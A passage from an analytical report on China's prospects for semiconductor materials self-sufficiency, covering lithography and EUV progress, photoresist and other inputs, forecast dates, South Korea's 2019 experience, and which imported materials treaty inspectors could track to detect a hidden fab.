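Lithography is the exception to this progress. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology and said it had delivered its first five machines. A fab is now testing the technology at 28 nanometres, several generations behind advanced logic.

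James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares a Chinese output of five DUV machines a year with 130 at ASML. About 350 ASML immersion scanners already run in China, so five more a year would add less than 2 per cent to the total. For the next few years, the amount of immersion resist Chinese fabs can use will therefore depend almost entirely on imported scanners.

### The EUV prototype

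An EUV machine would change which materials China needs. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype. Semafor's summary of the investigation, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), says former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* adds that the team finished it in early 2025 in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, with parts found on second-hand markets.

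The Chinese government aims to make working chips on the prototype EUV machine by 2028. People close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Both dates are for the first working chips, and volume production normally comes much later. The prototype had made no chips as of August 2026, according to James.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, the part of a lithography machine that generates the 13.5-nanometre light. The company says 90 per cent of the prototype's components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years, which would mean 2029 to 2031. The prototype's output is only 15 watts (Levi Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's production machines use several hundred. A weaker source makes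 the machine slower because each part of the wafer needs more time under the light.

Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts who spoke to the Korea Herald doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China had announced an ArF machine several years earlier, but that Ahn had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University suggested that China may also be publicising its progress because state-funded projects need results to show and announcements attract money. South Korea competes with China in chips, which may bias these experts, but the low power of the light source supports their caution.

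Full materials independence does not have to wait for EUV, since Chinese fabs already make 7-nanometre chips without it.

Success with EUV lithography could delay China's independence in chip materials. According to TrendForce, only three companies mass-produce EUV resist, all of them Japanese (JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu Chemical), and Chinese versions are still in research and development. If China had a working EUV machine by 2030 but no resist of its own, it would have to import a new material just as it was replacing the old ones. Japan might refuse to sell it. If Japan did sell it, Japanese export records would give treaty inspectors a new place to look, with unusually few suppliers to check. If China's EUV programme moved more slowly, ArF resist would remain the more important test of its independence for longer.

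### No forecast gives a date for every material

There appears to be no published forecast of when China could make advanced logic chips without any foreign material. Most forecasts that give dates address other questions, as the table shows.

| Date | Forecast | Who is speaking | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | More than 70% of wafers Chinese-made | State target | One material, mainly for older chips | KrASIA |
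| 2027 | 100% self-sufficiency in Beijing | Local-government target | Chips | The Standard |
| 2028 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | State target | One machine, for advanced chips | TechSpot |
| 2029–2031 | Commercial EUV light source | Company promise | One part of a machine | Jo |
| 2030 | 80% self-sufficiency | Industry plan | Chips of all generations | TrendForce |
| 2030 | Tested 7 nm line using only Chinese equipment | Industry plan | Tools for advanced chips | TrendForce |
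| 2030 | About 37% of demand by value | Outside estimate (Goldman Sachs) | Chips of all generations | The Korea Times |
| 2030 | 50–60% of equipment in Chinese fabs | Outside estimate (DBS) | Tools, mainly for older chips | Ling and colleagues |
| 2030–2035 | 60% of high-end equipment categories on offer | Company promise (AMEC, a toolmaker, with partners) | Tools | Ma |
| About 2031 | Mass production of KrF and ArF resists | Company promise (Xuzhou B&C) | Two materials, including those for advanced chips | TrendForce |

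Only the first and last rows are about materials. The wafer target comes from the central government, but it is not in a public law. Nikkei's sources call it an unspoken mandate and expect China to meet it, unlike some other self-sufficiency goals. Meeting it would still leave up to 30 per cent of the market to foreign wafers, and the executive quoted by Nikkei expects companies making more advanced chips to need them.

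Xuzhou B&C Chemical's target is more relevant to a hidden fab. In March 2026 its chairman, Fu Zhiwei, said the company aimed to mass-produce the main KrF and ArF resist materials for advanced processes within five years. According to TrendForce, B&C makes its own monomers, resins and light-sensitive compounds as well as finished resist, and once supplied the Japanese resist maker JSR. B&C reported a breakthrough in 14-nanometre immersion resist in 2024. If it meets its target, China might have an ArF resist with mostly Chinese ingredients by about 2031. The target covers one company's products, and fabs would still have to qualify them layer by layer.

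Researchers outside China have been less willing to name a year. In *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025), Oxford Economics called full self-sufficiency unlikely "any time soon" and expected photoresist and silicon wafers to be bottlenecks because advanced chips need such high purity. Kaiyuan Securities was more hopeful about wet chemicals. It expected Chinese fabs to test and buy more local products for fear that Japan might cut off supplies, but it also gave no date for replacing imports.

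Growing demand makes it harder to predict a date for self-sufficiency from today's market shares. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, as quoted by Handing Consulting, expects China's market for key chip materials, including those for packaging, to grow from 114 billion yuan in 2023 to 259 billion in 2028. If Chinese suppliers had 30 per cent of the 2023 market, they would have to sell more than seven times as much to meet all of the demand in 2028. Average shares also don't show when China could make the last few materials. A fab that can buy 95 per cent of its chemicals in China by value will still stop without the other 5 per cent once its stocks run out.

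## How reliable are those dates?

China has set self-sufficiency targets before, the best known of which was for 2025. South Korea had to replace imported chip materials quickly after Japan restricted three of them in 2019. Neither case exactly matches China's present position, but together they give some idea of how reliable the current dates are.

### Made in China 2025

In 2015 the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to strengthen ten industries, including chips and new materials. An advisory body then published a roadmap, the Green Book, with more than 250 targets, one of which was for Chinese suppliers to hold half of the home market for chips by 2020. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a review for the US Congress, puts the 2020 share at 16.6 per cent. The commission expected about 30 per cent by the end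 of 2025.

The usually quoted target is 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2025, but sources disagree about what it covered. The commission describes it as a goal for basic components and key materials across the economy. Others, including KrASIA's *'Made in China' chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency*, a Nikkei Asia article from 2021, treat it as a target for chips.

Estimates of China's chip self-sufficiency also vary with who makes them and what they count. According to KrASIA, the research firm IC Insights estimated that China made 16 per cent of the chips it used in 2020, or 6 per cent excluding the fabs that foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung run there. Chinese authorities put self-sufficiency at around 30 per cent. Wei Shaojun, deputy chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, used another measure and got 41.4 per cent for 2022, according to Tom's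 Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*, but still concluded that the 70 per cent goal was unachievable.

The commission's two figures imply growth of about 2.7 percentage points a year. At that pace, Chinese suppliers would reach 50 per cent, their target for 2020, in about 2033. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not count quite the same thing, but a 13-year delay is hard to explain by differences in counting alone.

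Chip materials resemble the industries in which the plan did worst. The commission found that China tended to miss its goals where a few strong foreign companies dominated and tightly controlled specialised know-how. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* similarly found that Chinese companies did best in capital-intensive industries, where demand was large and often state-supported, or where no global leader had yet emerged. Photoresist has had global leaders for decades. Four Japanese companies held 72.5 per cent of the world market in 2021, according to research quoted in The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2026).

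China also has a target for photoresist itself, which TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) gives as 40 per cent self-sufficiency in 2026. In July 2026 Chinese suppliers had no more than 25 per cent of the market even for the easiest resists, so China will almost certainly miss the target.

The optimists can point to targets that China has beaten. Catenaa's *China Exceeds Semiconductor Equipment Goals* (2026) reports that domestic suppliers had a 35 per cent share of chipmaking equipment in 2025, above a target of 30 per cent. But that target was set only earlier the same year, and the Green Book had called for 50 per cent by 2020. Carbon fibre is a better example because it is a material. The commission reports that Chinese producers' share of the home market grew from 12.5 per cent in 2015 to over 60 per cent in 2023. Demand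 for wind-turbine blades helped, and much of the output was mid-range fibre.

### South Korea after July 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film used mainly in displays. Exporters would need a separate licence for each contract. Japan cited lax Korean controls on the resale of sensitive goods, while the press linked the move to a dispute over wartime forced labour.

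Hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers, was the material that Korea replaced fastest. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates that the controls cut Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea by 96.8 per cent in the first three months. The estimate comes from comparing Japan's exports of the three materials to Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its sales to other countries. Over the following year, Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from 19,835 tonnes to 4,942, according to Korean customs figures in ETNews. Korean firms such as SoulBrain developed their own high-purity product, and buyers also turned to the United States and Taiwan.

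Even so, Korea's imports of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan rose again in 2021, to $11.12 million, according to Jeong's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. Korea also relied on China, which supplied about three-quarters of its hydrogen fluoride imports in 2020.

Photoresist took much longer.

| Period | Japan's share of Korea's photoresist imports |
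|---|---|
| 2018 | 93.2% |
| July 2018–June 2019 | 92.9% |
| 2019 | 88.3% |
| July 2020–May 2021 | 84.9% |
| 2022 | 77.4% |
| 2024 | 65.4% |

The first and last figures come from SemiMedia (2025). The 2019 and 2022 figures are from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, and the two for periods starting in July are from Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*. The share fell by about 28 points in six years. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in about 2038.

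Even that would not show that Korea was self-sufficient, because the table only shows where Korea's imports came from. A Korean fab that switched from a Japanese resist to an American one would lower Japan's share without using any more Korean resist. Makioka and Zhang found that the value of resist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold just after the controls began. The likely reason is that Samsung had started buying EUV resist there from a joint venture between imec and Japan's JSR. In 2021 JSR also bought Inpria, an American EUV resist company that Samsung and SK Hynix had invested in, according to Jang's *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share*.

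Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable change in trade in fluorinated polyimide. Asia Economy's *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization* reports that in the first five months of 2020, Korea's imports of the film from Japan rose 7.4 per cent and its photoresist imports rose 33.8 per cent, while its hydrogen fluoride imports fell 85.8 per cent.

This is partly because Japan never stopped selling. It soon approved exports of photoresist and polyimide, but held up liquid hydrogen fluoride until November 2019, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. The photoresist controls also applied mainly to EUV resist, which made up less than 1 per cent of the customs category by quantity. Korean fabs therefore had the strongest reason to replace hydrogen fluoride, which was probably also the easiest of the three materials to make. We can't tell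 from this episode how quickly Korea would have replaced photoresist if Japan had cut it off completely.

In some ways Korea's task was easier than China's. Its chipmakers were among the most advanced in the world, so local suppliers could test their products in excellent fabs, and Korea could still buy from Japan's allies. China has a much bigger chemical industry and a government willing to spend more, but Korea's experience offers little evidence that a country can replace every type of photoresist within five years.

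### Why the last material sets the date

China would be fully independent only once it could make the last material, which may happen long after the average material becomes available. For example, if 20 materials each became available at a random time between 2028 and 2038, the average date would be 2033, but the last would typically come in 2037.

The same effect appears in probabilities. Suppose there are 20 materials, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being domestic by some year. If their chances are unrelated, the probability that all 20 are ready is:

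0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (20 times) = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

China's chance of making all 20 materials is 12 per cent, even though it is very likely to succeed with each one. To have an even chance of making all 20, it would need a probability of about 97 per cent for each.

If the materials could only succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them succeed would be 90 per cent. It could not be higher, because the whole set can't be more likely to succeed than any one material in it.

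The chance of having all 20 materials on time depends on why they might be late. Some causes, such as cuts in state funding or a slump in fab construction, would affect all of them. Others would affect only one, such as a resin that contains too much metal or a gas that corrodes its cylinder. Suppose that half of each material's 10 per cent risk of being late is shared. There would then be a 5 per cent chance that all 20 are late together. Otherwise, each would have a separate chance of about 94.7 per cent of being on time. The overall probability of having all 20 on time would be 32 per cent.

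The evidence suggests that the unrelated case is closer to the truth. Korea's three materials came under the same restrictions on the same day, and the government supported replacements for all of them, but the outcomes differed. Chinese suppliers sell to many of the same fabs under the same national policy, but their market shares range from about half for wafers to under 1 per cent for ArF resist. Liao's *Inside China's Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up* lists wet chemicals, polishing materials and some gases among the faster categories, and advanced photoresists and precursors among the hardest.

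China is also not equally likely to succeed with every material. If it had a 99 per cent chance with each of 19 materials and a 30 per cent chance with the last, its chance of making all 20 would be between 25 and 30 per cent, depending on how strongly the outcomes were correlated. Extra progress on the 19 would make almost no difference. A forecast of full independence therefore depends mostly on the few hardest materials.

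Even 20 is a low number. *Japan Does Not Dare Cut Off Photoresist*, a July 2026 article by Shi Yanhong on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, points out that logic and memory chips need different ArF resists, and that different layers of one chip may need different formulas. A fab can sometimes change its process to work without a missing product, which shortens the list a little, but it then has to test the new process.

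Xuzhou B&C's 2031 target for KrF and ArF resists therefore looks early as a date for full independence, which would also require every other material to be ready. The second half of the 2030s fits the Korean record better, though the actual date could be much earlier or later.

### What could bring the date forward

The dispute between Japan and China is the most obvious factor that could bring those dates forward. It began in November 2025, when Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japanese military users and exports for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military, The Financial Express reported. It restricted exports to 40 Japanese entities in February, according to Michigan Public's *China restricts exports to 40 Japanese entities with ties to military* (2026). In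 June it barred exports to 20 more and put another 20 on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

Besides limiting what Japan can buy, China has limited what Chinese fabs can buy from Japan. Fabs use the gas dichlorosilane to deposit thin films containing silicon, and Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026). China's commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping case in January 2026 after a complaint from the Chinese producer Tangshan Sunfar. Under the ministry's preliminary ruling, importers have had to give customs a cash deposit since 8 September, equal to 99.2 per cent of the gas's value if it comes from Shin-Etsu or 80.8 per cent if it comes from Denal Silane. The ministry has not yet made its final ruling.

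The deposit gives Chinese fabs a strong reason to try Sunfar's gas. But the ministry could impose it only after finding that an existing Chinese industry was being harmed, so such deposits work only for materials that China can already make. This one could bring forward the date for dichlorosilane without changing the date for the slowest material.

A Japanese ban on photoresist could do more, but it is unclear whether one exists. Eastmoney, a Chinese stock-market site, reported in November 2026 that Japan had required case-by-case approval for ArF and EUV resist since November 2025, and that four Japanese makers had stopped taking new Chinese orders for both in June. Shi disputes this, noting that Japan has never put photoresist on its export-ban lists and that neither the companies nor Japan's specialist press reported a halt. Chinese customs data show that China imported 8,900 tonnes of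 photoresist from Japan between January and May 2026, with no sudden fall.

However, the customs data can't settle the question because they don't separate ArF resist from the rest. Imports at that pace would total about 21,000 tonnes a year. By the estimate used earlier, SMIC's advanced lines need about 42 tonnes of ArF immersion resist a year, or 0.2 per cent of that total, so imports for those lines could stop entirely without a noticeable change in the tonnage.

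Even a rumoured ban may change how fabs behave. An unnamed photoresist executive quoted in TMTPost's *Overseas Photoresist Prices Rise* (2026) said fabs were offering many more tests, and basic qualification now took 6 to 12 months instead of one to two years. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, although the executive has an interest in sounding confident.

Optimists can also cite recent sales. According to Shi, six of Nata's ArF products had passed customers' tests and gone on sale by the end of 2025. Shi puts Nata's photoresist revenue for the year at more than 20 million yuan, about double the 2024 figure for ArF resist. Shi also reports that B&C has begun supplying ArF resist in batches after passing tests at a leading Chinese fab.

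The state can also help by guaranteeing demand. *Mainland China Is Not South Korea* (2026), a commentary in the Taiwanese outlet i-Media, says that Shanghai and other places pay fabs at least 10 per cent of the cost of Chinese photoresist, and that officials consider a fab's use of domestic materials when deciding whether to approve it. Approval is probably the stronger incentive, because a company can't build a fab without it. One Chinese chipmaker told TMTPost that photoresist accounts for about 1 per cent of its costs, so a 10 per cent subsidy would save it about 0.1 per cent, far less than a fab could lose from one ruined batch of wafers.

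Chinese resists may advance fastest in new fabs. Some existing fabs have adjusted their processes to suit domestic products, but a new line can develop its process around a Chinese resist from the start, so it never has to switch. Founder Securities lists new lines among the opportunities that Chinese suppliers have used.

AI could shorten the search for resist formulas. A good resist has to print fine lines, react quickly to light and leave smooth edges, and improving one of these properties tends to make another worse. A model that predicted how a mixture would behave could save many laboratory trials. AI would help less with fab testing, because trial wafers would still take months to process. AI is improving quickly, so its effect is harder to estimate than that of anything else that could speed up the work, and it could make the dates above too late.

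### What could hold it back

Leading Chinese materials firms have passed qualification at big fabs but have so far received only small orders, according to an analysts' note that the finance site CFi summarised in November 2026. Whether they get more will depend on how consistent their batches are and how reliably they deliver. Liao explains that fabs are cautious because a resist has to match the scanner, the coating underneath, the developer and the etching step, so a fab that changes its resist may have to retune the steps around it.

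Foreign ingredients are another source of delay. CFi's *Mitsui's Takeover of JSR Speeds the Reshaping of the Photoresist Supply Chain* (2026) reports analysts' view that the main obstacle is now making the resins and monomers, not blending the resist. If a resist needs five imported ingredients, and China has a 90 per cent chance of replacing each of them by some year, the chance of replacing all five by then is 59 per cent, if each replacement is independent of the others.

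Japanese companies could also slow China down by continuing to sell to it. China accounts for about a third of world demand for photoresist, according to Shi, and losing those sales would make it hard for Japanese makers to recover their research costs. As long as Chinese fabs can buy good Japanese resist, they have less reason to risk their yields on a domestic product.

Finally, some of these products may have too few buyers to recoup the investment. The research firm TECHCET put the world market for chip photoresist of all types at only about $3.3 billion in 2025. If SMIC's advanced lines needed a dozen different ArF immersion formulas, each would sell about 3,500 litres a year. A Chinese company would have to develop each one, keep its quality constant and take it through qualification for perhaps one or two customers. The government could pay for that work, but it would have to fund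 each formula separately.

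## Which foreign materials are likely to remain longest?

Chinese fabs will probably keep using some foreign materials, called residual inputs here, after domestic suppliers have replaced most of the others. Which materials these are depends partly on the type of lithography. A fab with EUV machines uses them only for its finest layers and prints the rest with DUV light, so it needs nearly everything a DUV fab needs, plus several other products. China has no EUV machine that makes chips, so for now its production depends on the shorter list of DUV materials.

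### What a DUV fab would still need from abroad

The ingredients of ArF photoresist will probably be among the last DUV inputs that China replaces. More than 90 per cent of the liquid is solvent, and most of the rest is resin. It also contains a small amount of photoacid generator, a compound that releases acid when light splits it. When the fab bakes the wafer, each acid molecule sets off many reactions that let the developer dissolve the resin around it. ArF resists need a different family of polymers from KrF resists, whose resins absorb too much light at 193 nanometres.

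Japanese companies supply most of these ingredients. Toyo Gosei is a leading maker of photoacid generators, and Mitsubishi Chemical supplies resins. Harima, another Japanese resin maker, plans to start mass production at a new plant in June 2028 and roughly double its capacity.

Working out a formula is easier than making the material identically every time. A resin is a mixture of polymer chains of different lengths, and a small shift in the mixture between batches can change the width of the printed lines. Chinese ingredient makers also started late because, according to Founder Securities, China's resist industry grew so slowly that they had little reason to develop products for it.

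Developers usually search for new resins by manual trial and error, and the results vary too much for chipmakers, according to Yicai's *Shanghai AI Lab, Partners Develop Key Chipmaking Material*. Shanghai AI Lab's automated platform runs the reactors and keeps out oxygen, water vapour and metals. The lab's researchers worked with Hengkun, a Xiamen materials company, to turn a resin into a photoresist, which customers will test next.

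Chinese companies are also building capacity. *Dinglong Starts Mass Production at China's First Full-Process IC Photoresist Plant* (Tang, 2026) reports that the plant can make 300 tonnes of KrF and ArF resist a year. That is six times the ArF capacity that Nata claims, although the 300 tonnes includes KrF. But Nata said in October 2026 that its high-end resists were still in customer testing, according to National Business Daily. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, advises caution about Chinese chipmaking announcements, partly because they often serve political purposes. A reasonable guess is that resists with mostly Chinese ingredients will reach the easier ArF immersion layers around 2030 and the hardest ones in the mid-2030s.

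China should be able to replace foreign antireflective coatings sooner. These coatings stop light from reflecting off the wafer and blurring the pattern. A coating has to absorb the right amount of light, resist the solvent in the layer above it and etch away quickly afterwards, so suppliers tune it to particular resists. Japan's Nissan Chemical has nearly half the world market, and most of its main rivals are American or German. Hengkun already sells these coatings in China. Nissan's sales chief for chip materials worries about losing the company's position to Chinese competitors, which is better evidence of their progress than their own press releases.

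The newest deposition precursors could take China as long to replace as ArF resist. The difficult ones include compounds of hafnium, cobalt and ruthenium. A precursor molecule has to evaporate without breaking down, react once it reaches the wafer and leave almost no carbon or chlorine behind. Merck of Germany, Air Liquide of France, Entegris of the United States and Adeka of Japan are among the main suppliers, and they hold patents on many of the molecules. China already makes simpler precursors. The Chinese company Yoke Technology also owns the South Korean precursor maker UP Chemical, so some precursors sold by Chinese companies may still be made abroad.

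High-purity colloidal silica, a suspension of tiny silica particles in water, is the abrasive in many polishing slurries. The particles have to remove material quickly without scratching the wafer or adding impurities, and the best shape depends on the material being polished, according to Mitsubishi Chemical's *Commercialization of Ultra-High-Purity Colloidal Silica for State-of-the-Art Semiconductors*. The purest grades start from tetramethoxysilane, a liquid that manufacturers can purify much more thoroughly than the silicates in ordinary colloidal silica. Fuso Chemical of Japan dominates this market. Mitsubishi announced its entry in August 2026 and expects to begin production in October 2028, so even a large Japanese chemical company needs about two years to build a plant for a product it has already developed. China's Dinglong makes some of its own abrasive particles, and Chinese suppliers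 could plausibly cover most needs by about 2030.

DUV fabs also need photomasks. SMIC makes its most advanced masks itself, according to a 2026 reply from the Chinese mask maker Guanshi Technology to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. But a mask shop still has to buy mask blanks, usually made of quartz, and pellicles, the thin transparent covers that keep dust off a finished mask. Guanshi buys its quartz plates and pellicles from Japan and South Korea.

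China is trying to enter this business through acquisitions. In September 2025 Fusion New Material agreed to pay 68 billion won ($49 million) for the mask-blank operation of South Korea's SK Enpulse, as Yicai's *China’s Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material* reported. The deal closed in March 2026. The operation makes blanks for KrF and ArF masks. If production stays in South Korea, the blanks will still pass through Korean customs, though the seller will be Chinese. China's state chip fund has also taken a 25 per cent stake in Nantong Crystal, which makes synthetic quartz for mask plates, according to DQIndia's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*.

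Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made from natural high-purity quartz. The crucibles slowly dissolve into the melt, so any metal in the quartz can end up in the wafer. The best quartz sand comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Acid can wash impurities off the surface of a quartz grain but not out of its crystal structure, so a poor deposit can't yield the top grade at a reasonable cost. China announced promising deposits in Henan and Xinjiang in 2025. If the ore is good enough, China could end its dependence on foreign crucible quartz around 2030.

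Finally, fabs carry acids through pipes, valves and seals made of fluoropolymers, plastics related to Teflon, and replace these parts as they wear out. Chemours of the United States and Daikin of Japan make much of the purest resin, and specialists such as Entegris mould it into parts that must not release metals into the acid. China has a large fluoropolymer industry but mainly lacks the purity and precise moulding. A fab that lost its foreign supplier could keep old parts for longer while it tested Chinese ones, at some risk of leaks and contamination.

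### What EUV would add

EUV photoresist will probably be harder for China to make than any of the DUV inputs. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of an ArF photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. Random differences in where they land can leave a line ragged or a hole unopened, so the resist has to absorb as many photons as possible in a very thin film. Sumitomo Chemical is building a centre in Osaka to strengthen its supply of EUV and ArF resists, according to Indian Chemical News' *Sumitomo Chemical to build integrated Osaka facility for next-gen chips* (2026), so Japan's three mass producers may soon have more competition at home.

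Chinese researchers have developed a promising EUV resist, but it was still at the laboratory stage when TrendForce reported on it in July 2025. A team at Tsinghua University built tellurium, which absorbs EUV light strongly, into the backbone of a polymer. The bonds between tellurium and oxygen break easily under the light, which makes the resist sensitive.

Testing is a bigger problem. TMTPost's *Chinese Chip Inspection Is Starting to Use EUV* (2026) points out that researchers have to study EUV parts and materials at 13.5 nanometres, because results at longer wavelengths don't carry over. Japanese resist makers can test their resists on ASML machines. Chinese makers can do small exposures with research light sources, but they can't run thousands of wafers through a production scanner. Volume qualification will therefore have to wait for a reliable Chinese EUV machine.

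An EUV mask blank is a mirror, because nearly every material absorbs EUV light. Its maker deposits about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nanometres thick, on glass that barely expands when heated. A speck under the stack can distort every layer above it, and the damage is hard to repair. GII Korea, which sells market research, estimates that fabs scrap up to a quarter of their blanks when defects exceed five per square centimetre.

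MarketPublishers' *Global EUV Mask Blanks Market Research Report 2026* gives AGC and Hoya together more than 90 per cent of the market. GII Korea names AGC and Shin-Etsu instead. All three companies are Japanese, so Japan would have the important sales records whichever estimate is right. S&S Tech of South Korea could become an alternative supplier. Guanshi's filing cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will still have less than 5 per cent of the market for advanced masks in 2030, and that EUV masks will be their weakest area.

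The pellicle on an EUV mask has to let light through twice, before and after the mask reflects it, and survive the heat. Mitsui Chemicals (2024) chose carbon nanotubes for its newest version. Its plant can make 5,000 sheets a year, according to Bailey in *Mitsui Chemicals to set up mass-production facilities for CNT pellicles*. TrendForce reports that Lintec, a Japanese adhesive-tape maker, plans to make about 10,000 a year and could start in 2026. China may be able to manage without EUV pellicles at first, since some fabs have run EUV without them by inspecting masks more often. However, a particle on an uncovered mask can spoil every chip printed from it.

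The table gives rough estimates of when Chinese suppliers could meet the needs of advanced logic.

| Input | Needed without EUV? | Main foreign suppliers | When China could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoropolymer parts | Yes | United States, Japan | About 2030 |
| High-purity colloidal silica | Yes | Japan | About 2030 |
| High-purity quartz for crucibles | Yes | United States | About 2030, if the new deposits are good enough |
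| Antireflective coatings | Yes | Japan, United States, Germany | Early 2030s |
| DUV mask blanks and pellicles | Yes | Japan, South Korea | Early 2030s |
| Newest deposition precursors | Yes | Germany, France, United States, Japan | Early to mid-2030s |
| ArF resins and photoacid generators | Yes | Japan | Mid-2030s for the hardest layers |
| EUV pellicles | No | Japan | Mid-2030s or later |
| EUV photoresist | No | Japan | Late 2030s or later |
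| EUV mask blanks | No | Japan | Late 2030s or later |

The EUV dates assume that China has a usable machine in the early 2030s, and they would be later if the machine were. The DUV estimates are less sensitive to any single event, but a complete Japanese export ban could bring several of them forward.

### Which of these would help an inspector?

A material that is hard to copy may still be of little use to inspectors. The best material to track would have few suppliers and spoil within months, and a fab would need too much of it to carry in a suitcase. Ideally, only advanced fabs would buy it.

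Finished ArF immersion resist comes closest while China still imports it. The hidden fab imagined earlier would need about 4,200 litres a year to make its 60,000 wafers, and could not store the resist for long. Japanese makers have 76 per cent of the Chinese resist market, according to CFi's *Photoresist Replacement Speeds Up* (2026), so inspectors could get most of the sales records through one government. The main weakness is that memory fabs and older logic fabs also use this resist.

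Once Chinese companies can blend the resist themselves, inspectors would have to look at its ingredients, and the quantities shrink. Assume that 4 per cent of the resist is solid and that a tenth of the solid is photoacid generator:

4,200 kilograms of resist × 4% = 168 kilograms of solids, of which about 150 kilograms is resin and 17 kilograms is photoacid generator

The hidden fab would need very little photoacid generator each year. Making 100,000 chips at the low yield assumed earlier would take only about 2.3 kilograms. Such a small quantity doesn't make the arithmetic less accurate, because the hidden fab's share of national use is the same for this ingredient as for the resist. But it does make the material much easier to smuggle or to take from a research laboratory's allowance.

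Resin imports would still be a useful check on Chinese resist makers. On these assumptions, each kilogram of resin makes about 28 litres of resist. If China imported 1,500 kilograms of ArF immersion resin in a year, it could make about 42,000 litres of resist, roughly what SMIC's advanced lines need. A resist maker that declared half as much resist as its resin could make would have to explain where the rest of the resin went. But the foreign seller would know only which resist maker bought the resin, not which fab received the resist.

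EUV resist has a similar problem. Suppose a fab fits 60 chips on a wafer, half of them work, and ten layers each need one 2-millilitre coat of the resist. It could make 10,000 working chips from about 330 wafers and less than 7 litres of resist, or two bottles. But only a few companies make EUV resist, and it has little use without an EUV machine, so a sale to an unknown Chinese buyer would be alarming even if inspectors could learn nothing from the quantity.

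Some precursors are nearly as specific to advanced chips and are also used in small quantities. A 2-nanometre film of hafnium oxide on a flat 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 1.4 milligrams, which comes to 82 grams for 60,000 wafers. The fins of modern transistors increase the area several times, and most of the vapour is wasted, but a year's supply would probably still be a few tens of kilograms at most.

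Polishing takes far more material. If each wafer went through 25 polishing steps and each used 200 millilitres of slurry containing 3 per cent silica, the hidden fab would consume about 9 tonnes of silica a year. But most other fabs also buy colloidal silica, and so do wafer makers.

Mask blanks have the opposite weakness, because a hidden fab making one design could run for a long time on a few boxes of them. A 7-nanometre design made on DUV machines might need about 100 masks, but Guanshi notes that fabs use each mask repeatedly and order them by the set, usually when a design changes.

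Crucible quartz is the least informative input, because the wafer maker consumes it before the fab buys the wafers, and solar panel makers use much more of it. The table below lists inputs from most to least useful, with estimated quantities for 60,000 wafers a year. Shelf lives vary by product.

| Rank | Input | A hidden fab's annual use | Typical shelf life | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
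| 1 | ArF immersion resist | About 4,200 litres | 3–6 months | Memory and older logic fabs |
| 2 | Antireflective coatings for the same layers | About 4,200 litres | Months | Memory and older logic fabs |
| 3 | ArF resins | About 150 kilograms | Often over a year | Resist makers |
| 4 | EUV resist, if China has EUV machines | About 1,200 litres | Months | Other EUV fabs and researchers |
| 5 | High-purity colloidal silica | About 9 tonnes | About a year | Most fabs, wafer makers |
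| 6 | Newest deposition precursors | Tens of kilograms | Months to years | Advanced memory fabs |
| 7 | Photoacid generators | About 17 kilograms | Often over a year | Resist makers |
| 8 | Mask blanks and pellicles, DUV or EUV | Around 100 sets of one blank and one pellicle per design | Years with proper storage | Every mask shop |
| 9 | Fluoropolymer parts | Varies with wear | Years | Chemical, drug and battery plants |
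| 10 | High-purity quartz | None directly | Indefinite | Solar industry |

The four lithography liquids and ingredients at the top of the ranking would have the fewest irrelevant buyers for inspectors to rule out. EUV resist would rank higher if inspectors wanted to know whether a secret EUV line existed, rather than how many wafers it processed. It might also become easier to track, because Mitsui Chemicals, which makes EUV pellicles, agreed in November 2026 to buy the resist maker JSR, according to Nippon.com's *Mitsui Chemicals Announces Deal to Acquire JSR* (2026). One company would then hold sales records for two of the materials that EUV fabs buy.

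### Foreign-owned plants in China

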